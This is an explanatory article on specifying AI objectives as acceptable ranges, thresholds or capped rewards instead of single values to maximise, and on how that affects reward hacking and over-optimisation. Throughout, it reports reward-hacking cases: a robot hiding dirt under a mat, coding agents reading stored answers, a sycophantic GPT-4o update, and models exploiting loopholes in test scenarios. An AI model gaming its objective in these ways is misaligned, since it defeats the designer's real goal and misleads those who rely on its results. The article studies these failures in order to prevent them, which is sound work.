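# Specifying AI objectives as acceptable ranges instead of single reward values, and the effect on reward hacking

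## Reward maximisation and three kinds of range objective

Designers of AI systems usually state an objective as a number to maximise, such as points in a game, the share of test questions answered correctly, or the score one model gives another model's answer. An objective can also be a range. In the simplest version, the designer marks some results as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable, and the system has no reason to prefer one acceptable result to another. Interest in ranges comes mostly from a weakness of maximisation. The number is nearly always a proxy for what the designer wants, and a system that optimises the proxy strongly can end up worse at the real task.

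The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each situation it gives a probability to each possible action. A point reward function gives each action or result one number. Since chance enters both the world and the policy, the agent cannot maximise the total reward of any single run, so it maximises the expected total, the average over many runs:

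J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### A robot scored on visible dirt

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. In a version with invented numbers, the floor has ten patches of dirt every evening, and the robot earns one point for each patch that its camera no longer detects. Sweeping removes nine patches on half of the evenings and seven on the other half, for an expected total of 8 points. Laying a mat over the floor hides all ten patches and earns 10 points, so an agent that maximises the expected total lays the mat.

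Training here uses visible dirt as a proxy for the true objective, a clean floor. Sweeping scores 8 on the true objective and the mat scores 0. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) defines it similarly, as exploiting a misspecified objective for high reward without meeting the intended goal. The agent need not intend to deceive. Amodei and colleagues observe that, for the agent, a fault in the reward function is just part of how its environment works.

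Some cases are harder to classify as reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a coding task in which an agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored within its reach and wrote code to read them. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, counted these runs as reward hacking because earlier training had plausibly instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was really cheating.

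Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, so bleach use seems a reasonable measure of its work. But a robot rewarded for using bleach can increase its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

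Over-optimisation describes how this unfolds over time. The proxy and the true objective improve together at first, then the proxy keeps rising while the true objective levels off and falls. Several experiments have measured this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model may score very well on new examples, but the proxy that produces the score is a faulty measure of the true objective.

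### Training a language model against a reward model

Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. A run is usually one prompt and one answer, so there is a single reward and nothing to discount. Because nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, a reward model assigns the reward.

Around the time of ChatGPT's release, the standard training recipe had three steps, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers first took a model that could continue any text and fine-tuned it on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it would respond to a question instead of continuing it.

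Next they collect human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one; InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this. The developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a score. If the preferred answer scores a and the other scores b, the reward model's implied probability of that preference is

σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

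and training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%, equal scores to 50%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to the scores of every answer to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and a demand such as "score at least 3" means little until someone has worked out what a 3 from that particular reward model looks like. This is an awkward fact for anyone who wants to put a threshold on such a score.

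In the last step, the language model answers a further batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, but with a reward that combines several differently weighted signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Newer training procedures have many more stages and often add rewards for things a program can check directly, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

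Most developers also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood after the first step. KL divergence measures how far the two sets of output probabilities have moved apart. To compute it, one samples answers from the new policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours answers that the reference policy would almost never give. The number β sets the price of moving.

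Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the plain answer with probability 0.9 and the flattering one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. Keeping the reference policy gives an expected score of 1.2 with no divergence. Flattering half the time gives 2 at a divergence of 0.51, and flattering every time gives 3 at a divergence of 2.30. With β at 1, the scores after the penalty are 1.2, 1.49 and 0.70 respectively, so training settles near flattering half the time. With β at 0.1, they are 1.2, 1.95 and 2.77, so training settles near constant flattery.

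The penalty measures only distance from earlier behaviour, so it penalises an improvement and a hack equally if they shift the probabilities by the same amount. Lambert therefore treats it as a way to limit over-optimisation, not remove it, and considers over-optimisation unavoidable wherever the reward is itself a learned model.

A recent case in a widely used product shows how small the fault in a reward can be. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of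 its uses of "goblin". During training, mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them, and some of the resulting text ended up in the examples used to fine-tune later models. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause.

Although OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, it fits the definition because the proxy (a score for playful style) went up in a way that did not serve the aim. It also suggests why someone might want a range. One goblin in an answer is harmless and perhaps charming. The problem was how often goblins appeared, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the reward reflected how many were enough.

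More serious forms remain common in some models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the safety startup Gray Swan's figures for how often models exploited loopholes across 25 test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain with so few scenarios, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

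### Three meanings of "range"

Proposals to replace or soften the single reward value have similar names and often use the same notation, two numbers in square brackets, but the numbers bound different things.

A target range sets a lower and an upper limit on the result. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F (68 to 72) and 0 otherwise. Readings of 69 and 71.5 are equally good, and 73 is as bad as 90. A threshold has only one limit, such as "at least 68". With several measures, the range becomes a set, such as 68 to 72 degrees together with 40 to 60% humidity. The thermostat still maximises the expected time spent inside the range, so a point reward function can express a range. A designer can go further and make the range the whole objective, so that the agent may stop searching once it has any policy that meets it. Many policies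 may then qualify, and the range does not determine which of them to use.

Designers can also set thresholds on some measures while the agent maximises another. Suppose the cleaning robot is to remove as much dirt as possible using at most 50 millilitres of bleach. One policy removes nine patches with 120 millilitres, a second removes eight with 45, and a third removes six with 20. The second policy is best, because the first exceeds the limit and the third removes less dirt. Amodei and colleagues made a similar suggestion, which was to give an agent a limited "budget" of impact on its surroundings.

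The alternative is to combine everything into one number, for instance by subtracting 0.01 points per millilitre of bleach. The three policies then score 7.8, 7.55 and 5.8, and the robot empties the bottle. At 0.02 points per millilitre, the second policy scores highest again. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can always make up for a shortfall on another, and the designer has to guess the weights. This can go wrong in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A threshold on sycophancy would have ruled out that trade-off, but only if someone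 had been measuring it, and OpenAI's checks before launch did not. Thresholds also don't reduce the incentive to exploit the measure still being maximised, so the robot can stay within its bleach limit and still raise its score by laying the mat.

An interval-valued reward sets lower and upper bounds on the reward for an action. The bounds express doubt or disagreement about how good the action is, not what is acceptable. Suppose the robot finds a slip of paper. Throwing it away is worth 2 if the slip is litter and −10 if somebody needs it, so the reward lies somewhere in [−10, 2]. Putting it aside is worth 1 either way. If the robot knew that 5% of such slips matter to someone, it could calculate that throwing the slip away has an expected reward of 1.4, and would throw it away. The interval doesn't include that probability, so the designer must add a rule for choosing under doubt. Comparing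 the worst cases favours putting the slip aside, while comparing the best cases favours throwing it away. The "reward uncertainty" that Amodei and colleagues proposed is similar, but it gives the agent a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which contains more information than an interval.

The three kinds of objective can appear together. For example, a designer might set a threshold on a measure whose value is uncertain. But evidence for one kind is not automatically evidence for another. A finding that cautious agents do well with uncertain rewards provides very little evidence about whether a thermostat band prevents reward hacking.

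### Satisficing and capped rewards

In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people and firms seldom have the information or computing power to find the best option. Instead, they set an aspiration level, look at options one by one, and take the first that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". On this account, someone selling a house decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, perhaps raising the price if good offers come easily and lowering it if they do not. Simon's argument was based on the difficulty of search, while the argument in AI safety is that a thorough search for the highest score tends to find the places where the score is wrong.

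Amodei and colleagues introduced a simple related idea, reward capping, to the AI safety literature in 2016, as one of a dozen or so preliminary ideas against reward hacking. The designer sets a maximum, and any higher reward counts as that maximum. They thought this might work against strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose the cleaning robot can try to trigger a software fault that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and registers 2,000 points. Without a cap, each attempt has an expected reward of 20, compared with 8 for sweeping. With a cap of 8 points, the expected reward of an attempt falls to 0.08.

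They also saw that a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes to the dirt. With the cap at 8, sweeping earns 8 on good evenings and 7 on bad ones, an average of 7.5, while laying the mat earns 8 every time, so the robot still does better with the mat. If the cap is lowered to 7, both policies earn exactly 7, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Amodei and colleagues also warned that the cap might have to cover the total reward instead of the reward at each step. If the cap is one point per step, a robot can keep making messes and cleaning them up to collect more points for as long as it runs.

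## What a range asks of an agent that a reward function does not

With the cap at 7, the cleaning robot had no reason to prefer sweeping to laying the mat. That tie was an accident of where the cap fell, but a target range creates ties by design. A point reward function ranks all policies by expected total, with ties only where totals happen to match, whereas a range sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking those within either group.

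A heating controller with a target range of 19 to 21 degrees Celsius has no reason to move from 20.9 to 20. This indifference appeals to people worried about strong optimisation. But the controller also has no reason to prefer 21.5 to 35, so if it can't reach the range, it has no guidance on which temperature to choose unless the designer adds some.

An agent with a range may also behave differently depending on whether it has reached the range. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points to studies of foraging in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake is below their needs and reliable ones when it is above. For example, suppose an animal that needs 10 units of food can choose between a steady 8 and an even chance of 4 or 12. Both options average 8, but only the gamble can provide enough. If the animal needs only 6, the steady source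 is safer because the gamble falls short half the time.

Much of reinforcement learning rests on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true. Some ranges are only another way of writing a reward, and all of them would be if the hypothesis held without conditions.

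### Turning a band into a reward

A designer can pay the heating controller in the same way as that thermostat, 1 inside the band and 0 outside. For a single temperature reading T, the expected reward is

E[r] = 1 · P(19 ≤ T ≤ 21) + 0 · P(T outside the band) = P(19 ≤ T ≤ 21)

so an agent that maximises this reward maximises the probability of being in the band. The ties have mostly gone. A policy that stays in the band 99% of the time beats one that manages 98%, and 99.9% beats both, whatever the extra tenths cost in fuel or in anything else that the reward omits (a danger that a later section takes up). To let the controller stop, the designer has to put the range on the probability itself, for example by accepting every policy that stays in the band at least 95% of the time.

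This conversion is easy because a single reading shows whether the temperature is in the band. A range on a total is harder to convert. Suppose a heater can use 1 or 2 kilowatt-hours in the morning and 1 or 2 in the evening, and the designer accepts a daily total between 2.5 and 3.5. The standard theory uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If the evening state contains no record of the morning's use, no Markov reward can give a total of 1 for each acceptable day and 0 for each unacceptable one. The rewards for the two acceptable days (1 then 2, and 2 then 1) would have to sum to 2, and those for the two unacceptable days (1 then 1, and 2 then 2) would have to sum to 0. But both pairs of days contain the same four rewards, one for each morning choice and one for each evening choice, so their sums must be equal.

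Adding the morning's use to the state solves the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows a similar dependence on what the state records. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions identically, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then the totals under one are the totals under the other, rescaled and shifted. This rules out, for instance, using a new Markov reward to apply a standard risk-aversion formula to an existing total. A tree-shaped environment is an exception, because only one path leads to each state, so the state records the whole history. But the designer would then need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour in another one. The theorem doesn't directly settle the heater's case, because it covers only transformations that preserve the order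 of totals, and a band does not preserve that order.

### Averages and individual outcomes

A room that is at 0 degrees on half the days and at 40 on the other half has an average temperature of 20, in the middle of the band, and is never comfortable. A designer therefore has to decide whether a range applies to the expected value or to each outcome. With f equal to 1 inside the range and 0 outside, the two versions are

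f(E[total])  and  E[f(total)]

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the form with f outside the expectation among the ways to state an objective. Meeting one version does not guarantee meeting the other. A room that is at 20 degrees on 95% of days and at 60 on the rest is nearly always in the band, but its average is 22, which is outside it. The average is guaranteed to lie in the band only if every outcome does.

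An acceptable range for an expected value can express a requirement that no reward function can. Suppose the expected temperature must fall within a narrow band around 20 degrees, and treat each day as a separate run. A controller that always produces 0 degrees fails, as does one that always produces 40, but one that tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between them succeeds because its expected temperature is 20. Under any reward function, the coin-tosser's expected reward is the average of the other two controllers' expected rewards, so it cannot score higher than both.

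More generally, Skalse and Abate proved that if a designer ranks policies by several expected totals, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards would do so. A single Markov reward therefore can't rank policies by how many thresholds they meet, or express the goal of maximising one total subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. This test is demanding because the reward has to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one on top. They argue that the full ranking matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The task is much easier for a designer who would be happy with one particular acceptable policy, because some Markov reward makes that policy optimal if it is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

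The bleach limit from the previous section makes the robot's task a constrained Markov decision process, which *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes as having several reward functions, one to set the objective and the others to restrict what policies may do. Removing nine patches takes 120 millilitres of bleach, and removing eight takes 45. If the limit of 50 applies to expected use, the robot does best by using 120 millilitres on one evening in fifteen and 45 on the rest, which averages exactly 50 millilitres and about 8.07 patches. No penalty per millilitre makes the robot prefer this mixture to the alternatives. If the penalty is above 1/75 of a point, the robot always does better with 45 millilitres, and if it is below, with 120. At exactly 1/75, every mixture ties, including using 120 every evening. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues,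 2021) likewise concludes that no stationary reward function, meaning one that stays the same over time, can express the wider class of goals that includes constrained problems.

That mixture would also surprise a designer who wanted less than 50 millilitres on every evening. The same problem arises with the "aspiration sets" in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which are convex sets of acceptable expected totals for one or more measures. One example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. Since the instruction covers expected totals, a shopper could follow it by tossing a coin and buying either twenty oranges or nothing.

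Dima and colleagues offer two ways to control individual outcomes. An agent can favour actions that keep the variance of the total low. If the room's average is exactly 20 and its standard deviation is half a degree, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 75% of days fall within a degree of 20. Alternatively, the designer can measure events, scoring 1 if an event happens and 0 if not, so that the expected total is a probability. A heating designer could then accept any policy for which the pair (probability of being in the band, probability of exceeding 30 degrees) lies in

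[0.95, 1] × [0, 0.001]

This limits outcomes without requiring the agent to maximize or minimize either probability. A later section describes how their algorithm finds policies that meet such a set.

### Tasks given as sets of acceptable policies

A designer can also specify acceptable behaviour directly, rather than through a measured result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a reward-maximising agent, Bob, through a Markov reward function. In one version, the task is a "set of acceptable policies", which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state).

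Abel and colleagues distinguish two standards for success. Under the "equal" standard, all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected total reward, and every other policy gets less. Under the "range" standard, the acceptable policies may differ in expected total reward, as long as each gets more than every unacceptable policy. "Range" here refers to these differing totals, not to a target range.

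The looser standard covers more tasks. In an environment with two states and two actions, suppose Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward function can make only the three acceptable policies tie for best, because the unacceptable one would then tie with them. But if the second action earns slightly less reward than the first in both states, the unacceptable policy comes last. Bob then has a reason to prefer some acceptable policies to others, which Alice never wanted.

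Other tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. Suppose Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one of the two states, and either assignment is acceptable. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state, because in each state one policy takes one action and the other policy takes the other. But then using the same action in both states is also optimal, which Alice doesn't want. The heater's problem with its morning and evening use has the same structure. A more natural example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only Bob's position. Bob may go in any of the four directions, but he may not turn. The reward can depend on where Bob is and which way he steps, but not on which way he stepped before.

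To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. A suitable function existed more often under the range standard than under the equal one, and less often as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

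When a suitable reward does exist, Alice can find one efficiently. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, she computes how often it takes each action in each state. A linear program then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same total, and makes that total higher than the other policies' totals by the widest possible margin. If the widest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. The method requires a complete model of the environment, and the reward it finds may not work in a different one. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

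*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that a Markov reward with enough separate components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but it gives no algorithm for checking whether a given number of components is enough. This is mildly encouraging for designers who want to put ranges on several measures. But all of these results assume that Alice has chosen the right set. They show that she can sometimes express with a set what she can't express with a reward, but they don't show whether Bob could exploit a mistake in the set.

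### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward function, with expected totals J₁ and J₂, are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Ties on one side do not count as hacking.

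In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice of rooms, because ignoring only one room can never make a worse set of rooms score higher than a better one.

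The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomize its choice. Cleaning all three rooms earns the highest proxy reward (2) and the highest true reward (3), and cleaning none earns the lowest of both. Always cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2, which is half the maximum proxy reward but two-thirds of the maximum true reward. A robot that cleans all three rooms with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans none earns an average proxy reward of 1.2 and an average true reward of 1.8. Switching from always cleaning the attic and the kitchen to this random policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

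This works for nearly any imperfect proxy because expected reward is linear:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the expected, discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. When a robot picks between two policies at random, its score is the corresponding average of their scores. If some policy stands at different points on the two scales between worst and best, as attic-and-kitchen does at one-half and two-thirds, a mixture of the best and worst policies with a probability in between will reverse the order. So the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward is constant. Skalse and colleagues extend this to policies that choose randomly at each step based only on the current state. The result still holds if one considers only policies within a fixed margin of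 the best score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The conclusion changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. As long as the policies do not all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The two must tie before they swap, and a reward that turns a strict preference into a tie is unhackable. In an environment with two states and two actions, however, they found that a non-constant reward could make at most one pair of the four deterministic policies equal. No reward there can therefore sort the four into acceptable and unacceptable groups with only ties inside each, as a range does.

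The theorem applies fully to a band that the designer has converted into a reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a step-shaped proxy for a bell-shaped true reward, which is hackable even though it looks like a harmless simplification. Suppose true comfort is 10 at 20 degrees, 4 at 21 and 0 at 22. Staying at 21 earns the full band reward of 1, while an even chance of 20 or 22 earns an average of only 0.5. But the gamble gives an average comfort of 5, compared with 4 for staying at 21. This hack is mild enough that few people would mind it, but it still meets the definition.

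An agent that stops at any acceptable policy isn't trying to raise a score, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. But a range set on an imperfect proxy can still accept a policy with a lower true score than one it rejects. With a threshold of 1.1 on the room-cleaning proxy, the robot that cleans everything with probability 0.6 passes, and the robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen fails, despite its higher true score. As before, the problem comes from linearity.

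A target range may still reduce the harm, because the theorem shows only that a bad swap exists, not how bad it is or how likely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition may be too strict. For example, it counts the possibility that a dishwashing agent could score poorly on dishes while solving climate change, which training on dishes would hardly ever discover. They conclude that designers must restrict the available policies, limit optimisation, or find alternatives to reward maximisation, and they mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative without testing it. A target range is one way to limit optimisation. Its protection depends on how bad the worst acceptable policy is and how likely the agent is to pick it. For the office robot with its mat, the worst acceptable policy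 is very bad, since a mat that hides all the dirt passes any threshold on visible dirt.

### Values without a common scale

Some critics of reward maximisation argue that even a perfect set of measurements would not supply a single number to maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, assumes people can always weigh their values on a common scale. In the paper's example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They might prefer neither option without finding the two equally good. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the choice, but for many people it would not. Single scores can't represent this case, because they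 always make one option better or the two equal.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion through population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Maximising total wellbeing can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. Maximising average wellbeing can favour adding a few tortured people over adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else. Philosophers have proved that some sets of plausible principles cannot all hold, because together they rank populations in a circle. Eckersley would let an AI system leave some comparisons open. At least two in the circle must stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. He thinks the problem already matters for systems that help allocate doctors' time or medical tests.

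Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention keeping some values within a range while maximising others as one way to combine different values. The designer of a range still has to make trade-offs between values, and makes them when drawing its boundary. Dima and colleagues acknowledge this for their own method, in which "any trade-offs are built into the aspiration set itself". The instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit treats one apple as a substitute for one orange. Separate thresholds can rule out some substitutions entirely. Suppose a designer scores freedom and security from 0 to 10 and requires at least 6 on each. A life that scores 6 on both is acceptable, but one that scores 5.9 on freedom and 10 on security is not, because no amount of security can make up for the missing tenth of a point.

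A range leaves the designer fewer comparisons to make, because only the boundary needs settling. This helps when people agree on a minimum but disagree about the ideal. But a range is a crude way to represent incommensurable values. It treats scores of 7 for freedom and 8 for security the same as 7 for both, although anyone who cares about security would prefer the first. Eckersley's partial order would keep that preference and leave open only the hard comparisons.

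The emigrant's dilemma is also one of the cases where thresholds help least. If the poor democracy scores 9 for freedom and 3 for security, and the secure autocracy scores 2 and 9, a threshold of 6 for each value rules out both countries, but the emigrant still has to live somewhere. Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty for his proposal is how to act when the objective doesn't determine a choice. He suggests that a system could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal.

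## When stopping short of the maximum limits over-optimisation

A target range lets an agent stop before maximising the proxy. This protects the true objective only if further optimisation would have damaged it, which depends on where the proxy is wrong.

### The measured rise and fall

Most later work builds on measurements from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

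The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score over the initial model, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

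d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak distance, d*, is βd*. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4). It falls back to zero at a distance of 7.39 (a KL divergence of 55).

Under this formula, a designer who misjudges the peak by a factor of two loses less by stopping too early than too late. For any α and β, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the largest possible gain, while stopping at twice the peak distance keeps 61%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula probably fails very close to the initial model, where it implies an infinite slope.

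Larger proxy models had a lower β, which moved the peak to a higher divergence. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual KL penalty acted like early stopping. It only made training settle sooner, and the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

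They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The gold score followed the curve d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so a divergence limit that suits one method can be badly wrong for the other. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This is mildly encouraging for target ranges, which limit the score itself. The proxy score at the peak is called the proxy point, and a later section explains how developers try to locate it.

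Later work has found the same shape elsewhere. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, note that Rafailov and colleagues observed an inverted U in 2024 with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Their own question was how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

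σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence reaches roughly log(pM), the comparisons can't support any further gain. This budget grows very slowly with the data, since 500 times as many comparisons add only about 6.2 to it.

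Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data by varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and like Gao and colleagues they used no human judgements. They also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, an optimised policy's gain can grow at the same rate as the ceiling in their formula. But the theory doesn't predict the fall in gold score that makes stopping worthwhile.

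A bound on the proxy also has to change when the reward model does. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements several times during training. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, their formula implies that four equal rounds quadruple both the distance to the peak and the largest gain. They did not test this, and they expect it to stop holding after some number of rounds.

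### Scores that are too good to be true

An upper bound on the proxy can exclude individual outputs with implausibly high scores, which a limit on divergence can't do. Suppose that for 99% of a model's outputs the proxy equals the true value, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are exploits with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 0, so an agent that maximises the proxy picks an exploit.

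Now suppose the agent instead draws outputs at random until one scores at least 2. About 2.3% of ordinary outputs score that high, so the share of exploits among the outputs it accepts is

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.0228 + 0.01) ≈ 31%

The ordinary outputs that pass average 2.37 in true value, but the exploits lower the overall average to 1.64. If the agent accepts only scores between 2 and 4, it accepts no exploits and the average true value is about 2.37.

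| Proxy scores accepted | Share of exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 2% | 0.78 |
| 1 or more | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 or more | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 or more | 88% | 0.39 |
| 2 to 4 | 0% | 2.37 |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 3.26 |

Without an upper bound, the result rises and then falls as the threshold is raised, as in Gao's curve, even though the agent never maximises anything. Raising a threshold also optimises the proxy. With the upper bound, raising the lower bound from 2 to 3 improves the result.

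A limit of 4 is sensible here because only about one genuine output in 32,000 scores higher, and above 4 exploits outnumber genuine outputs by more than 300 to 1. To set the limit, the designer needs to know what scores good work can plausibly reach, but not what the exploits look like. The limit does exclude a few excellent outputs. It must reject scores above 4 rather than count them as 4, because otherwise the exploits would tie with the best genuine outputs and make up over 99% of the tied group.

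The example favours the band because every exploit scores 10, which is too high to pass. An exploit that scored 3 would pass. A later section covers this problem.

### When a cap only loses value

Suppose instead that there are no exploits, and that the proxy score U is the true value V plus an independent error X. If V and X both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, Gao and colleagues show that

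E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances, the expected true value is half the proxy score at every level. A score of 4 means an expected true value of 2, and a score of 10 means 5. The proxy overstates the true value, but a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

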